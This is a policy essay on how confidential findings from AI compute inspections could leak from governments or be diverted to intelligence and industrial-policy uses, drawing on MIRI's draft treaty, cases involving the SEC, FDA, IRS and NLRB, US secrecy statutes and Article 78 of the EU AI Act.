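The appointment makes it harder to build a firewall, meaning a legal or organizational barrier that stops findings from leaving the inspecting body or being used for another purpose. A firewall usually works by separating the people who hold the information from those who would like to use it. If one person leads both groups, he has to ignore in one role what he learned in the other, and nobody outside can check whether he does.

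### A treaty under which inspectors withhold nothing

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22, one thousandth of the European threshold. Countries would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in total in 2025.

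Before a monitored run starts, the country must send the treaty's technical body an estimate of the run's FLOP and all of the training code and data. The body's staff review the code and data under supervision, on site or through a secure channel, with access logs and protections against copying. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve the run in writing, and they may not take data or storage devices away. The technical body can later request saved copies of the model, including the finished one.

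The draft's earlier provisions are fairly careful with secrets, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, including monitoring data and inspection results. The body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. Each country uses this material in its own verification effort, which builds on its intelligence services. The paragraph sets no limit on what else they may do with it.

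Under these terms, an intelligence service that reads an inspection report to check compliance is not spying, because everyone has agreed to it. It would be spying if the service passed the developer's methods to a national company or used a network diagram to plan a theft. The draft would make this misuse very hard to detect, since the service could lawfully hold the files.

But the draft also requires the technical body to take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets. After a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspected site, inspectors may share only information relevant to the agreement, and only with the treaty's Executive Council. Governments cannot get access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees. However, the council's initial members are the United States and China, which also receive the technical body's files unfiltered, so the protections work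 mainly when sensitive details never enter those files. Training code may well enter them, because the draft lists it as part of the required report. On a literal reading, Chinese intelligence could obtain an American developer's code, and the NSA could obtain a Chinese developer's.

Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on grounds of trust. They expect both governments to insist on reaching their own conclusions rather than accept an international body's assurance alone. Sharing everything with both also makes it harder for either to claim that the inspectors favored the other. The treaty would make some secrets less valuable too, because it bans research that advances general AI abilities and allows only approved methods in monitored runs, so a company could not lawfully use a rival's unapproved technique to pull ahead.

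That last point holds only while the treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty might fail and list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks. If the treaty collapsed, both governments would keep what they had learned and could use it in the race that followed.

The draft also gives inspection findings a military use. As a last resort, Article XII lets countries use cyberattacks, seizures and military strikes to stop the development of superintelligence. The two governments that receive details of every monitored cluster could therefore attack one. They would need its location to enforce the treaty, but it is much less clear that they need the layout of the building's doors, cables and cooling.

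The draft also protects some spying. It allows countries to verify compliance through "national technical means", a term from arms control that usually suggests satellites but here includes cyber and signals intelligence. Countries promise not to interfere with one another's lawful use of these means or impede it through deliberate concealment. But good network security keeps out foreign hackers, including those checking compliance, so a developer would want to know which of its defenses count as concealment.

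### Finding sites that nobody declared

Inspectors who know only what a developer has declared will have trouble finding what it has hidden, which is one reason to involve intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think voluntary declarations would fail between rivals because each would assume that the other was hiding chips. They would search for chips by combining supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power use, public information, whistleblowers and state intelligence.

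They also argue that inspectors need to locate chips before they can rely on technical checks. In principle, a chip could send a distant inspector a signed report on the software it is running. But such methods are at an early stage, and if inspectors don't know where the chips are, the owner could probably get around them, for instance by declining to install the necessary update.

Location checks could also be used to gather intelligence. A chip that reports its position could help officials discover that a buyer has diverted a shipment to a banned country, but anyone who controls or hacks the reporting channel would also learn where the owner's data centers are. The owner may worry that the feature can do more than check location, such as read data or turn off the chip, and cannot easily rule this out without examining the design. Officials could avoid part of the risk by collecting only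 the country a chip is in, which may be all they need to enforce an export rule and reveals far less than a street address.

The case for using intelligence leads is weaker when a government is checking companies on its own territory. Officials can compel chip sellers and electricity suppliers to hand over records, and it is difficult to power a cluster of thousands of chips without leaving such records. Officials may still want a tip about a shell company or a foreign site, but they could begin with the business records. A treaty inspector who suspects a hidden cluster inside a rival's military base has fewer alternatives to intelligence.

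### Would a one-way flow work?

One possible compromise is to let intelligence agencies give inspectors tips without seeing the evidence the inspectors collect. An agency could tell inspectors about a suspicious building, and they would decide for themselves whether the tip justified a visit. After examining the site, they would report only whether the developer had broken the rule. The agency would never see the logs, code or measurements behind that finding.

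This gives inspectors the leads they need and protects most of what developers want to keep secret. But even a yes or no can reveal a lot if the agency chooses the question. Suppose outsiders know only that a training run used between 5 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range. The agency first asks whether the total exceeded 1.6 × 10^26, which is the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. It then asks about the middle of whichever half remains. After five answers, the top of the remaining range is only about 1.24 times the bottom:

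1,000^(1/2^5) = 1,000^(1/32) ≈ 1.24

The agency would then know the total about as well as many insiders do, without seeing any documents. To prevent this, inspectors should say only whether the total exceeds the legal threshold, however the tip is worded.

Inspectors can also carry information out in their memories. The MIRI draft suggests placing auditors from the United States and China inside high-risk organizations. An auditor who later returned to a government laboratory or intelligence service would still remember some of the organization's methods, even after obeying every rule about documents. A one-way system therefore needs staff who work only for the inspecting body, and probably a waiting period before they can take an intelligence job. These restrictions would shrink the pool of recruits in a field where few people have the necessary skills.

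The tips themselves need some control. Intelligence agencies commonly share information on condition that the recipient not pass it on without permission, and Scher and colleagues suggest that the treaty's technical body could adapt such practices. Such a condition protects the agency's sources but, as they note, can keep the information even from oversight bodies. An agency curious about a particular developer could then send inspectors on a thin pretext, and the developer would never learn why they came. The inspecting body could reduce this risk by refusing tips that seem weak and by keeping a sealed record of every tip, which a judge or inspector general with security clearance could read.

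A strict one-way rule would occasionally be awkward. For example, an inspector who found signs of a foreign hacker in a developer's network could not tell the intelligence services. The simplest solution is for the inspector to tell the developer, which can then ask the government for help and choose what to hand over.

A one-way flow looks workable when a government is checking its own companies. The regulator needs to know whether a developer crossed a threshold, and it can act without any intelligence agency seeing the raw evidence. A one-way flow would probably fail between the United States and China, because each would want to examine the evidence itself. They could still share less than the MIRI draft requires. The technical body could give both governments chip counts, power readings and FLOP totals, while their inspectors read the code and data at the facility and left them there.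 The draft already bars inspectors from taking data away, so the main change would be to stop the technical body from sending out the same data.

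## How do company secrets leak from government offices?

In the best-documented leaks of company secrets from government offices, hackers broke in or staff misused their access. Officials can also take secrets to a new job, lose them by accident, or lawfully release them in response to a public-records request. The main cases come from finance, drug regulation and tax. None involves a compute inspection, but the agencies held similar material, namely unpublished company records that outsiders would pay for or want to expose.

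### Hackers and the SEC's filing system

American public companies send their financial reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) through an online system called EDGAR, which handles more than 1.7 million filings a year, according to MeriTalk's *SEC Acknowledges Hack Detected in 2016*. Before an official filing, a company may send a test file to check that the system will accept it. Some companies' test files contained real quarterly results that had not yet been made public.

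The SEC (2019) alleged that a Ukrainian hacker, Oleksandr Ieremenko, got past EDGAR's login controls in 2016, copied test files and passed them to traders. The traders allegedly used the files to buy and sell shares shortly before at least 157 earnings announcements between May and October 2016, and made at least $4.1 million.

In 2021 a federal court ordered Ieremenko to pay $12.4 million and one of the traders, Andrey Sarafanov, to pay $3.3 million. According to the SEC, neither had answered the complaint. Ieremenko's penalty was about three times the profits of the whole scheme, and Sarafanov's was about three times his own profits, but a court can do little to a hacker it cannot reach. The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service, State Department Offer Up to $2 Million Dollar Reward* (2020) had announced rewards of up to $1 million each for information leading to the arrest and conviction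 of Ieremenko and an alleged accomplice.

The SEC was also slow to understand what it had lost. It detected the intrusion in 2016, but its chairman, who took office in May 2017, learned of it only that August, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Eval of the EDGAR Systems Governance and Incident Handling Processes*. The trading described in the charges had ended about ten months earlier. A developer whose secrets were stolen this way would have had no chance to change its passwords, move its equipment or bring forward an announcement.

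Companies voluntarily included real earnings in files they sent to test the SEC's EDGAR system, and the system accepted them. The SEC did not need real figures to check whether a file would load. After the hack, it began to review which types of data it collects through EDGAR and whether EDGAR is the right way to collect them, as Markets Media's *SEC Strengthens Cybersecurity Profile* describes. An agency that sets up a portal for compute records could avoid this mistake by telling developers to test it with invented numbers.

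### Insiders who already had access

Cheng Yi Liang, a chemist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had access through his job to the agency's password-protected database for tracking new drug applications. From about July 2006 to March 2011, he checked it for news of experimental drugs and traded in the companies' shares before the FDA announced its decisions. Using the accounts of relatives and acquaintances, he bought shares when the news was good and bet on the price falling when it was bad.

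Liang's profits and avoided losses came to more than $3.7 million, according to the Justice Department's *Former FDA Chemist Sentenced to Prison in FDA Insider Trading Case* (2012). A judge sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.7 million. To guard against this kind of abuse, the FDA required him to declare his investments and outside income on an annual form, but he left the trades off. In 2009 alone he made about $1.04 million that he did not declare.

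Liang did not need a rival drug company to see the database in order to profit from it. Similarly, an official who learns during a compute inspection that a developer has cancelled a large chip order could bet against the chipmaker's shares, even if the developer is not publicly traded.

In 2019 and 2020, Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, stole the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of the wealthiest Americans. He wanted publicity and gave the records to two news organizations. According to the Justice Department's *Former IRS Contractor Sentenced for Disclosing Tax Return Information to News Organizations*, he searched the database with broad terms to hide whose returns he wanted. He then uploaded the files to a private website, because the IRS watched for large transfers from its own devices, and saved copies on personal devices,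 including an iPod.

Many more companies than people had their data exposed. The IRS told the House Judiciary Committee (2025) that it had sent notices to 405,427 taxpayers, of which 89 percent, or about 361,000, were business entities. Some of these may be partnerships and holding companies that belong to the wealthy individuals, so the number of separate firms whose secrets Littlejohn took may be lower. Investigators first identified about 79,000 victims in early 2024, and the IRS's estimate reached roughly 406,000 that November, four years after Littlejohn's last disclosure. *Thousands of Notifications to Taxpayers Affected by the Large-Scale Data Breach* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that about 12,200 of the warning letters came back undelivered.

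Littlejohn received five years in prison and a $5,000 fine. He appealed the sentence and lost (Tillman, 2026, *Trump tax leaker Littlejohn loses appeal of prison sentence*). His victims have a weaker remedy. Federal law lets taxpayers sue the United States if an officer or employee wrongly inspects or discloses their returns, but Littlejohn was a contractor, so a company might first have to argue that he counted as an officer or employee. A law on compute inspections could prevent that dispute by making the government liable for its outside experts as well as its staff.

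Trump sued the IRS for $10 billion. The settlement gave him an apology but no money, and created a $1.776 billion fund for other people who say the government has mistreated them, according to CBS News' *Trump settles $10 billion lawsuit against IRS over tax returns*. A judge later said he had filed the suit for an "improper purpose", according to CBS News' *Judge rebukes Trump and DOJ over IRS lawsuit* (2026). Because Trump was suing agencies under his own control, his settlement is a poor guide to what an ordinary company could recover.

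### The disputed case of the labor board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) investigates complaints about unfair treatment of workers, and its files include companies' proprietary information. NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) describes allegations made in April 2025 by Daniel Berulis, a member of the NLRB's IT staff. He alleged that a team from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, had entered the board's systems the month before. He said colleagues told him that the team had demanded accounts with almost unlimited power to read, copy and alter data, and had asked that nobody log what it did. He said he then saw about 10 gigabytes of data, nearly all of it text, leave the network, and that the logs that should have recorded the transfer were missing.

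The NLRB rejected this account. Its acting press secretary said that DOGE had neither requested nor received access, and that an internal investigation had found no breach. A White House spokesperson told NPR (2025) that the DOGE team had been "extremely public and transparent" in its work across the executive branch, "including the NLRB". That reply does not address the missing data and seems inconsistent with the board's claim that DOGE never asked for access.

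Berulis supplied technical records, and 11 specialists reviewed his account for NPR. One of them, a former FBI cybersecurity official, called it alarming but said nobody could prove who was responsible without an investigation. The board's inspector general had opened one by May, according to FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach* (2025). Opening an investigation does not establish that Berulis was right, and the episode is not a proven leak of company secrets.

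It does show how hard a leak is to prove or disprove without logs. A European rule lets the Commission make a developer switch off its logging during a model evaluation. If it does, the Commission needs to keep its own record of what the evaluators copy, somewhere they cannot edit it.

NPR's legal experts also worried that companies with cases before the board could learn about their opponents, and they named SpaceX, which belongs to Elon Musk, who was then effectively leading DOGE. Nobody has shown that SpaceX received anything. But a developer would have the same concern about any government adviser who has a stake in a competitor and can open its file. (Agencies may also pass files to each other deliberately and legally, which is a separate problem from a leak.)

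### Officials who change jobs

An official who leaves for private industry takes what he remembers with him, and he may still have friends at the agency. The SEC accused Gordon Johnston, a former deputy director of the FDA's generic drugs office, of exploiting such a friendship. According to the summary in *Insider Trading Bull's-Eye*, a report by the trade publication Pink Sheet, Johnston joined the generic drug industry's trade association and "tricked" a former colleague into telling him about a generic version of the drug Lovenox. The SEC said he was secretly working for a hedge fund.

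The information in that accusation was current, so Johnston could not have taken it with him when he left. A ban on former inspectors working for rivals would therefore cover only part of the risk. The agency would also need to tell its staff not to discuss open cases with former colleagues, even when the question sounds innocent.

Remembered secrets are harder to police than copied files, because a former inspector who uses what he remembers leaves no download record. Developers have a similar fear about private evaluators who work for several laboratories. The risk therefore comes partly from the small number of people with the right skills, whoever employs them.

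### Mistakes

Staff can also expose secrets by losing equipment or mishandling information. MeriTalk reports that in 2014 the SEC's inspector general found that the agency could not locate some laptops that may have contained nonpublic information, and that employees had sent nonpublic information outside secure channels. The findings don't show that a trader or competitor obtained anything, and MeriTalk mentions no financial loss or punishment.

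The likely mistakes in a compute inspection are mundane. Someone might attach a developer's job logs to an email meant for another company, or publish a report whose blacked-out text readers can still copy. Encryption makes a lost laptop much less serious, but it does not help when an employee sends a readable file to the wrong person. The agency can limit that damage by keeping the most sensitive records on a system that cannot send email.

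### Release under freedom-of-information law

The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a journalist or a competitor, request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of the Act's exemptions applies. Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the agency obtained from a person or company. Much of what a developer tells an inspector would not be a trade secret in the narrow sense, so its protection depends largely on what counts as "confidential".

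For decades, courts generally read "confidential" narrowly when the government had compelled a company to supply the information. The company or the agency had to show that release would probably cause substantial harm to the company's competitive position, or would make it harder for the government to get such information in the future. A developer would have had to persuade a judge that a rival could actually use its chip count, perhaps with expert witnesses on both sides.

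The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper, the Argus Leader, had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store took in from food stamps. A lower court ordered the release because it did not think the likely harm to the stores was substantial. The grocers' trade association appealed, and the Supreme Court ruled in its favor. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information can qualify without that assurance.

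Suppose a journalist asks an agency for a developer's utilization figure. If the developer keeps the figure private and the agency promised to do the same, the agency now has a strong case for refusing, even if nobody can say exactly how a rival would benefit. That case fails if the developer has already published the figure in a technical paper. Developers should therefore ask for a written promise before they hand over records, and label only the parts they really treat as secret, because marking everything "confidential" gives officials little help in deciding what to withhold.

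The exemption still has gaps. It lets an agency withhold information but does not itself forbid release, so a developer that wants release prohibited needs another law. It covers information obtained from a person, but it is less clear whether that includes an inspector's own opinion or readings from the government's own sensor. An inspection law could remove the doubt by stating that measurements of a developer's equipment count as the developer's information. State agencies, including any that enforce California's or New York's AI laws, follow separate state records laws.

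The ruling makes lawful release a smaller danger for developers than hacking or insider abuse, but outsiders who cannot see a model's FLOP figure also cannot check whether officials applied the threshold fairly. An agency could publish whether each model is legally above or below the threshold without publishing the figure.

### Do private auditors leak less?

This list of famous government cases doesn't show whether public agencies leak more often than private auditors. To compare the two, a researcher would need to know how many organizations of each type held company secrets, for how long, and how many leaked them, including leaks that nobody announced.

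The EDGAR hack gives us a reason not to assume that corporate secrets are safer with private firms than with government offices. Before the SEC hack, the wider scheme stole more than 150,000 press releases from the business wire services that companies pay to distribute their news, and traders made over $100 million from them, according to the magazine CFO. That is roughly 24 times the known profit from EDGAR, but the newswire thefts involved far more documents, so the gap does not measure how well each holder defended itself.

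Known cases of both kinds also come from places where leaks are unusually easy to notice. Littlejohn's material appeared in newspapers, and SEC staff exposed the EDGAR traders by analyzing share trades and finding what the successful bets had in common. Nobody keeps a similar record of how an AI company chose its training method. If a rival quietly used a leaked technique, its next model might improve a little sooner than expected, and investigators would struggle to tell this from good research. The public record therefore probably misses some of the leaks that developers fear most, from both agencies and private auditors.

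### Copies and years

Each additional copy of a secret gives thieves another place to look, whatever the true leak rate is. Suppose 12 bodies hold a developer's compute file, including the inspectorate, a few outside experts, a cloud contractor and some other agencies. Suppose also that each has a 2 percent chance of a breach in any year, a figure invented for illustration, and that these chances are independent, meaning that a breach at one body doesn't change the chance of a breach at another.

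Each body has a 98 percent chance of getting through the year safely. The chance that all 12 do so is 0.98 multiplied by itself 12 times, so the chance of at least one breach is:

1 − 0.98^12 ≈ 0.215, or about 21.5 percent

For a secret, this is the right thing to calculate, because one leak can be enough to give it away. The same method works for longer periods, by multiplying the number of copies by the number of years:

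| Bodies holding a copy | Kept for 1 year | Kept for 5 years | Kept for 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 3 | 6% | 26% | 60% |
| 12 | 22% | 70% | 97% |

An agency can reduce the risk of a leak by sharing a file with fewer bodies or deleting it sooner, and doing both reduces the risk most. Three copies kept for five years carry the same risk as one copy kept for 15. The tax data that Littlejohn gave to his second set of journalists covered more than 15 years. A tax agency may need returns that old, but officials who have settled whether a training run crossed a threshold probably don't need its job logs for that long.

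Leaks at different offices are probably not independent of each other, because the offices often use the same software and contractors, and their networks may connect. NPR notes that the labor board's cloud system links to those of other agencies. Attackers also reuse methods that work, as Ieremenko allegedly did when he moved from hacking newswires to hacking EDGAR.

If each of the 12 bodies has a 2 percent chance of a leak in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is between 2 and 24 percent. It is 2 percent if leaks come only from a shared flaw that exposes all 12 at once, and 24 percent if no two bodies ever leak in the same year. The figure for independent leaks is near the top of this range, and shared weaknesses would tend to lower it. But each body's own chance may rise as copies spread. For example, a password stolen from a careless contractor could also open the files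 of an inspectorate that had been fairly secure on its own.

The table also treats a leak in year 15 as equal in harm to one in year 1, but a FLOP total clearly becomes less sensitive with age. An agency should ideally leave the records that stay sensitive longest, such as floor plans and failed experiments, with the developer. If it does hold them, it should delete them first. It can keep the FLOP figure and a short note of how it reached its decision, in case the developer appeals.

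## Can findings pass to industrial-policy agencies, and do firewalls stop them?

Government agencies can often lawfully share company information with each other. In the United States, general secrecy laws mainly stop officials from publishing what they learn, and do much less to stop them from giving it to another department. The EU's rules are tighter, but other laws can still require a transfer. A firewall can block most of these transfers if a statute names who may receive the information and for what purpose. But the American laws closest to such a firewall, which cover census answers and tax returns, have both failed in important cases. Congress suspended census secrecy during the Second World War, and in 2025 the tax agency gave immigration officials about 47,000 addresses through a procedure that a federal appeals court considers probably illegal.

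### What the Trade Secrets Act forbids

The main American law on officials who disclose company secrets is section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which lawyers usually call the Trade Secrets Act. It makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose, "to any extent not authorized by law", information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations, equipment, profits or spending. It covers what officials learn during an examination as well as what companies file. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal.

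That description is broad enough for nearly everything in a compute file, including chip counts and job logs. The penalty is fairly light, though, while the same chapter allows up to ten years for an official who leaks market-moving crop information before its release date. Section 1905 also covers fewer people than a developer might expect. It lists federal staff and a few other groups, such as employees whom private companies lend to agencies under one exchange program, but it does not mention ordinary contractors. The section might therefore not cover an outside expert whom an agency hires to read a developer's code. Section 1906, on bank examinations, avoids this gap by covering examiners "public or private".

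Prosecutors must also prove the official knew that agency policy, a regulation or a law forbade the disclosure, according to the Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors. That would be very hard if he was following his own agency's written policy when he sent a developer's file to another department.

### How wide "authorized by law" is

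In August 1981, the Justice Department told its intelligence-policy lawyers that the Commerce Department could share export records with law enforcement and intelligence agencies without considering each case separately (*Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act*, 1981). The records contained customers' names, prices and shipping dates.

The opinion relied first on the Paperwork Reduction Act, which lets agencies share information they collect through standard forms or record-keeping rules, unless another law forbids it. That law must forbid sharing between agencies or disclosure to anyone outside the agency; a ban on publication is not enough. The export law banned only public release, so it did not prevent sharing.

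According to the opinion, the commerce secretary could share other records with these agencies if he decided that withholding them would be contrary to the national interest. He could decide this for a whole category of information at once, and the president could direct him to do so, as President Carter had done.

The Justice Department read the remaining statute, the Trade Secrets Act, as requiring only that a disclosure be "authorized in a general way by law". The authority could come from a subpoena, a congressional committee's request, a suitable regulation, or the necessary implication of a statute. In a footnote to its opinion, the department conceded that nobody had settled whether the Act applies to transfers within the government at all. The Act seems to apply if read literally. Earlier opinions had avoided the question by finding some authorization each time.

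Congress has since replaced the export law of 1979, and a court could disagree with the Justice Department. But the sharing rule is still in the U.S. Code, in *Cooperation of agencies in making information available* (2018), so the general argument still matters for a compute inspection. According to the opinion, the rule covers answers to identical questions, or records kept under identical rules, from ten or more persons. If a law required a dozen developers to file the same compute worksheet, the rule would probably cover those worksheets. It might not cover notes from a visit to one developer's data center, which is much more intrusive, in which case the agency would need some other authority to share them.

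Officials at the receiving agency face the same penalties for unlawful disclosure as those who collected the information. But these penalties apply only to disclosure. An official in a subsidy office who reads that a developer is short of chips could use that information to give its rival a grant, without disclosing it to anyone.

The debates that the opinion quotes help explain this gap. In 1979 members of Congress worried that foreign and domestic competitors would learn exporters' prices and customers, so they restricted public release of this information. That solution is reasonable if the government is neutral between competitors, but it works less well if the government favors one of them.

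### Inspections under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act comes closest in American law to a general power to inspect compute. Section 705 (U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*) lets the president demand reports from a company, inspect its records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as far as he considers it necessary or appropriate to administer the Act. The power lasts while the Act is in force and for two years after. Since 2003 the section has expressly covered studies of whether American industry can support national defense, so an industrial-policy agency would need only a slightly broader reading to use it. Anyone who willfully refuses to comply can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both.

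Before an inspection, a competent authority must define the inspection's scope and purpose, and officials must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. This check spares companies from answering the same question twice, but it also gives agencies a reason to ask each other for files before inspecting.

Under section 705(d), nobody may publish or disclose information that the president considers confidential, or that the developer has asked him to treat as confidential, unless he determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. The section does not require him to consult a judge or warn the developer before he makes that determination.

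It is unclear whether section 705(d) keeps information from other agencies. Part of the 1979 export law used almost the same words, forbidding officials to have information "published or disclosed" unless withholding it was contrary to the national interest. The Justice Department read that wording as a ban on release to the public. Congress did write a stronger ban in 1953, when it added a paragraph to section 705 about unpublished data from the government's price-control office. Officials could not disclose that data "either to the public or to another Federal agency", with exceptions for Congress, the Justice Department and the needs of national defense.

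Congress struck out the 1953 paragraph in 1992, long after the price-control office had closed. A government lawyer could argue that Congress would have mentioned other agencies in section 705(d) if it had meant to cover them. A developer's lawyer would reply that "disclosed" must mean something more than "published". A developer should not rely on either reading. A new inspection law could settle the matter by reusing the 1953 phrase "or to another Federal agency".

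### Article 78 of the EU AI Act

Article 78 obliges the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who helps apply the AI Act to respect the confidentiality of what they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes developers' technical documents as reaching the AI Office through a confidential channel that Article 78 protects.

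Margoni and King point out that Article 78's protection is subject to the exceptions in the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which permits disclosure where EU law requires or allows it. Recital 167, the Act's explanatory note on confidentiality, lists trade secrets alongside enforcement of the Act, public and national security, and criminal and administrative proceedings. It does not rank these interests, although they can easily conflict. Article 78 also lets the European Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have signed confidentiality arrangements.

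A developer cannot block every transfer by calling its whole file secret. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet*, a data-protection case, the EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket claims of trade secrecy and required an authority to weigh the interests case by case. Margoni and King, who discuss the case, propose a similar procedure for AI. The company would have to justify its claim, and a competent authority would decide and record its reasons so that others could review them.

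Margoni and King mainly want to stop developers from hiding too much from the public, but their procedure could also restrain officials. An industrial-policy agency that wanted a compute file would have to explain why it needed the file to someone who gained nothing from the transfer. The Commission would be an awkward choice to hear such requests, because it both enforces the AI Act and finances European AI infrastructure.

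### Why industrial policy raises the stakes

Industrial-policy agencies try to strengthen particular industries or companies with tools such as subsidies, licenses and share purchases. They can have good reasons to want compute data, such as forecasting electricity demand or spotting a chip shortage. But figures for individual companies would also show them which developer is struggling and which is about to overtake a national favorite.

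In September 2021, during a global chip shortage, the US Commerce Department asked companies throughout the chip supply chain to complete a questionnaire by 8 November. It asked chipmakers for their inventories, their order backlogs and the three largest customers for each product. Answering was voluntary, but Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, warned that she could use compulsory measures if companies did not cooperate.

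The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which manufactures for companies that compete with each other, promised not to reveal sensitive customer information. It answered by the deadline but left out data on specific customers, which a competitor would most like to see. Samsung answered too, and South Korean press reports said it also withheld customer details.

In January 2022 the department published combined results. Its best-known finding was that the median chip buyer's inventory had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five in 2021. To calculate that, officials needed individual buyers' inventory figures but not TSMC's customer list.

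The Commerce Department has since acquired a direct financial interest in Intel. In August 2025 the government agreed to take 433.3 million Intel shares, about 10 percent of the company, at $20.47 each. It paid the $8.9 billion from grants and other funds it had already awarded to Intel. The department, which signed the agreement, also controls exports of advanced chips, including those of Intel's rivals Nvidia and AMD, and houses CAISSI, the model-testing unit formerly called CAISI.

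On a holding of that size, each $1 rise in Intel's share price adds about $433 million to the value of the government's stake. A developer's chip orders would show whether it planned to buy from Intel or from a rival, months before either company reported the sales. Intel described the government's stake as passive, with no seat on its board and no special right to information. Those terms limit what officials can learn from Intel, but officials could still pass information to the company. The stake suggests a motive for misusing inspection findings, but it doesn't show that anyone has misused them. A ban on sharing between agencies would not be enough, because an official could carry a file from CAISSI to the people who manage the Intel stake without leaving the Commerce Department.

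The most detailed official accusation that a government used reviews to extract technology is against China. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative published the results of an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the United States respond to unfair foreign trade practices. The office found that Chinese authorities used ownership restrictions, licensing and other approvals to pressure foreign companies into transferring technology. Companies seeking approval might have to disclose detailed technical information to expert panels, whose members could have ties to Chinese competitors.

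China denied this, saying that no Chinese law forced companies to transfer technology and that companies transferred it voluntarily under commercial contracts. In 2019 it adopted a foreign investment law that forbids officials from using administrative means to force transfers.

The American findings deserve some caution because the United States was a party to the dispute and used them to justify tariffs. Some of the evidence came from companies that stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, so outsiders cannot check their accounts. Still, the method is plausible. A reviewer who controls a permit that a company badly wants can obtain information without spying or theft, by asking more questions than the decision requires. Any government that made a compute inspection a condition of selling a model could do the same.

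### The parts of a firewall

A firewall needs several parts, because an official can move information in several ways.

| Part | Route it closes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limitation | An agency reuses a compute file to allocate subsidies or chips | A purpose as broad as "national security" permits almost anything |
| Ban on use in other proceedings | A tax, trade or criminal investigator uses the file as evidence | The file can still suggest where to look for other evidence |
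| Separate unit | Colleagues in the same department read the file | The head of the department may control both units |
| Access logs | Staff browse or copy files without a reason | Nobody independent reads the logs |
| Limits on later employment | An inspector takes his knowledge to a subsidy office or a rival company | He talks to former colleagues |
| Deletion dates | A later government finds a new use for an old file | Other offices keep their copies |
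| Criminal penalties | An official knowingly breaks the rules | A superior's policy or order makes the transfer look authorized |
| Outside monitor | An agency's leaders break the rules together | The monitor lacks access, or cannot report what it finds |

Purpose limitation is probably the most important safeguard against industrial-policy use, because it restricts use as well as disclosure. The stated purpose has to be narrow. "To determine whether a model's training compute exceeds the legal threshold" would rule out using findings to decide on subsidies, whereas "to support American leadership in AI" would allow it. The law should also list the permitted recipients and state that general sharing laws, such as the paperwork rule, do not add to that list. Otherwise an agency could still obtain findings under one of those laws.

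A separate unit needs its own staff as well as its own office. The United Nations recognized this when it replaced UNSCOM with a new Iraq inspectorate, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than experts on loan from governments. In a domestic inspectorate, staff on loan from an industrial-policy agency would have a similar conflict of interest, because that agency would decide their next promotion.

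Access logs and penalties depend on each other. Prosecutors can do little to enforce a criminal ban if nobody recorded who opened the file. Even a perfect log will not deter an official who knows his superiors approve of what he is doing, so somebody outside the agency has to be able to read it.

### Census answers in wartime

US census law shows how strong a firewall inside a single department can be. The Census Bureau belongs to the Commerce Department, but the law bars even the commerce secretary from using an individual answer for anything except statistics. Staff who disclose an answer can go to prison for up to five years. These protections also cover the bureau's surveys of businesses.

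The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, demanded the St. Regis Paper Company's own copies of reports it had sent to the Census Bureau. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that the census confidentiality law protected only the bureau's copies. Congress extended the protection to companies' copies the following year. A law on compute inspections should also protect developers' copies of any worksheets they prepare for inspectors, or another agency could demand them.

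The more serious failure came during World War II. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which let the commerce secretary give census information to other agencies for use in the war. The Census Bureau supplied detailed local counts of Japanese Americans, which helped the army remove them from the West Coast and imprison them in camps. In August 1943 it also gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of Japanese Americans in the Washington area.

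Congress had suspended the secrecy rule, so the penalties for breaking it did not protect anyone. The full rule returned when the wartime provision expired in 1947. The historian Margo Anderson and the statistician William Seltzer published their evidence of the 1943 transfer only in 2007, too late for the people on the list to object.

A later Congress can amend or repeal any firewall set by ordinary statute. Deleting the records is the best protection against this, since officials cannot hand over what they have destroyed. The Census Bureau keeps old returns as a historical record, but that reason hardly applies to a developer's job logs.

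### Tax secrecy and the immigration authorities

In the tax dispute, by contrast, the secrecy law stayed in force but officials failed to follow its conditions. Congress adopted strict limits on sharing tax information after Watergate exposed abuses under President Nixon, according to The Straits Times' *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*. Section 6103 of the tax code bans disclosure except in the cases it lists, which makes it much stronger than the Trade Secrets Act.

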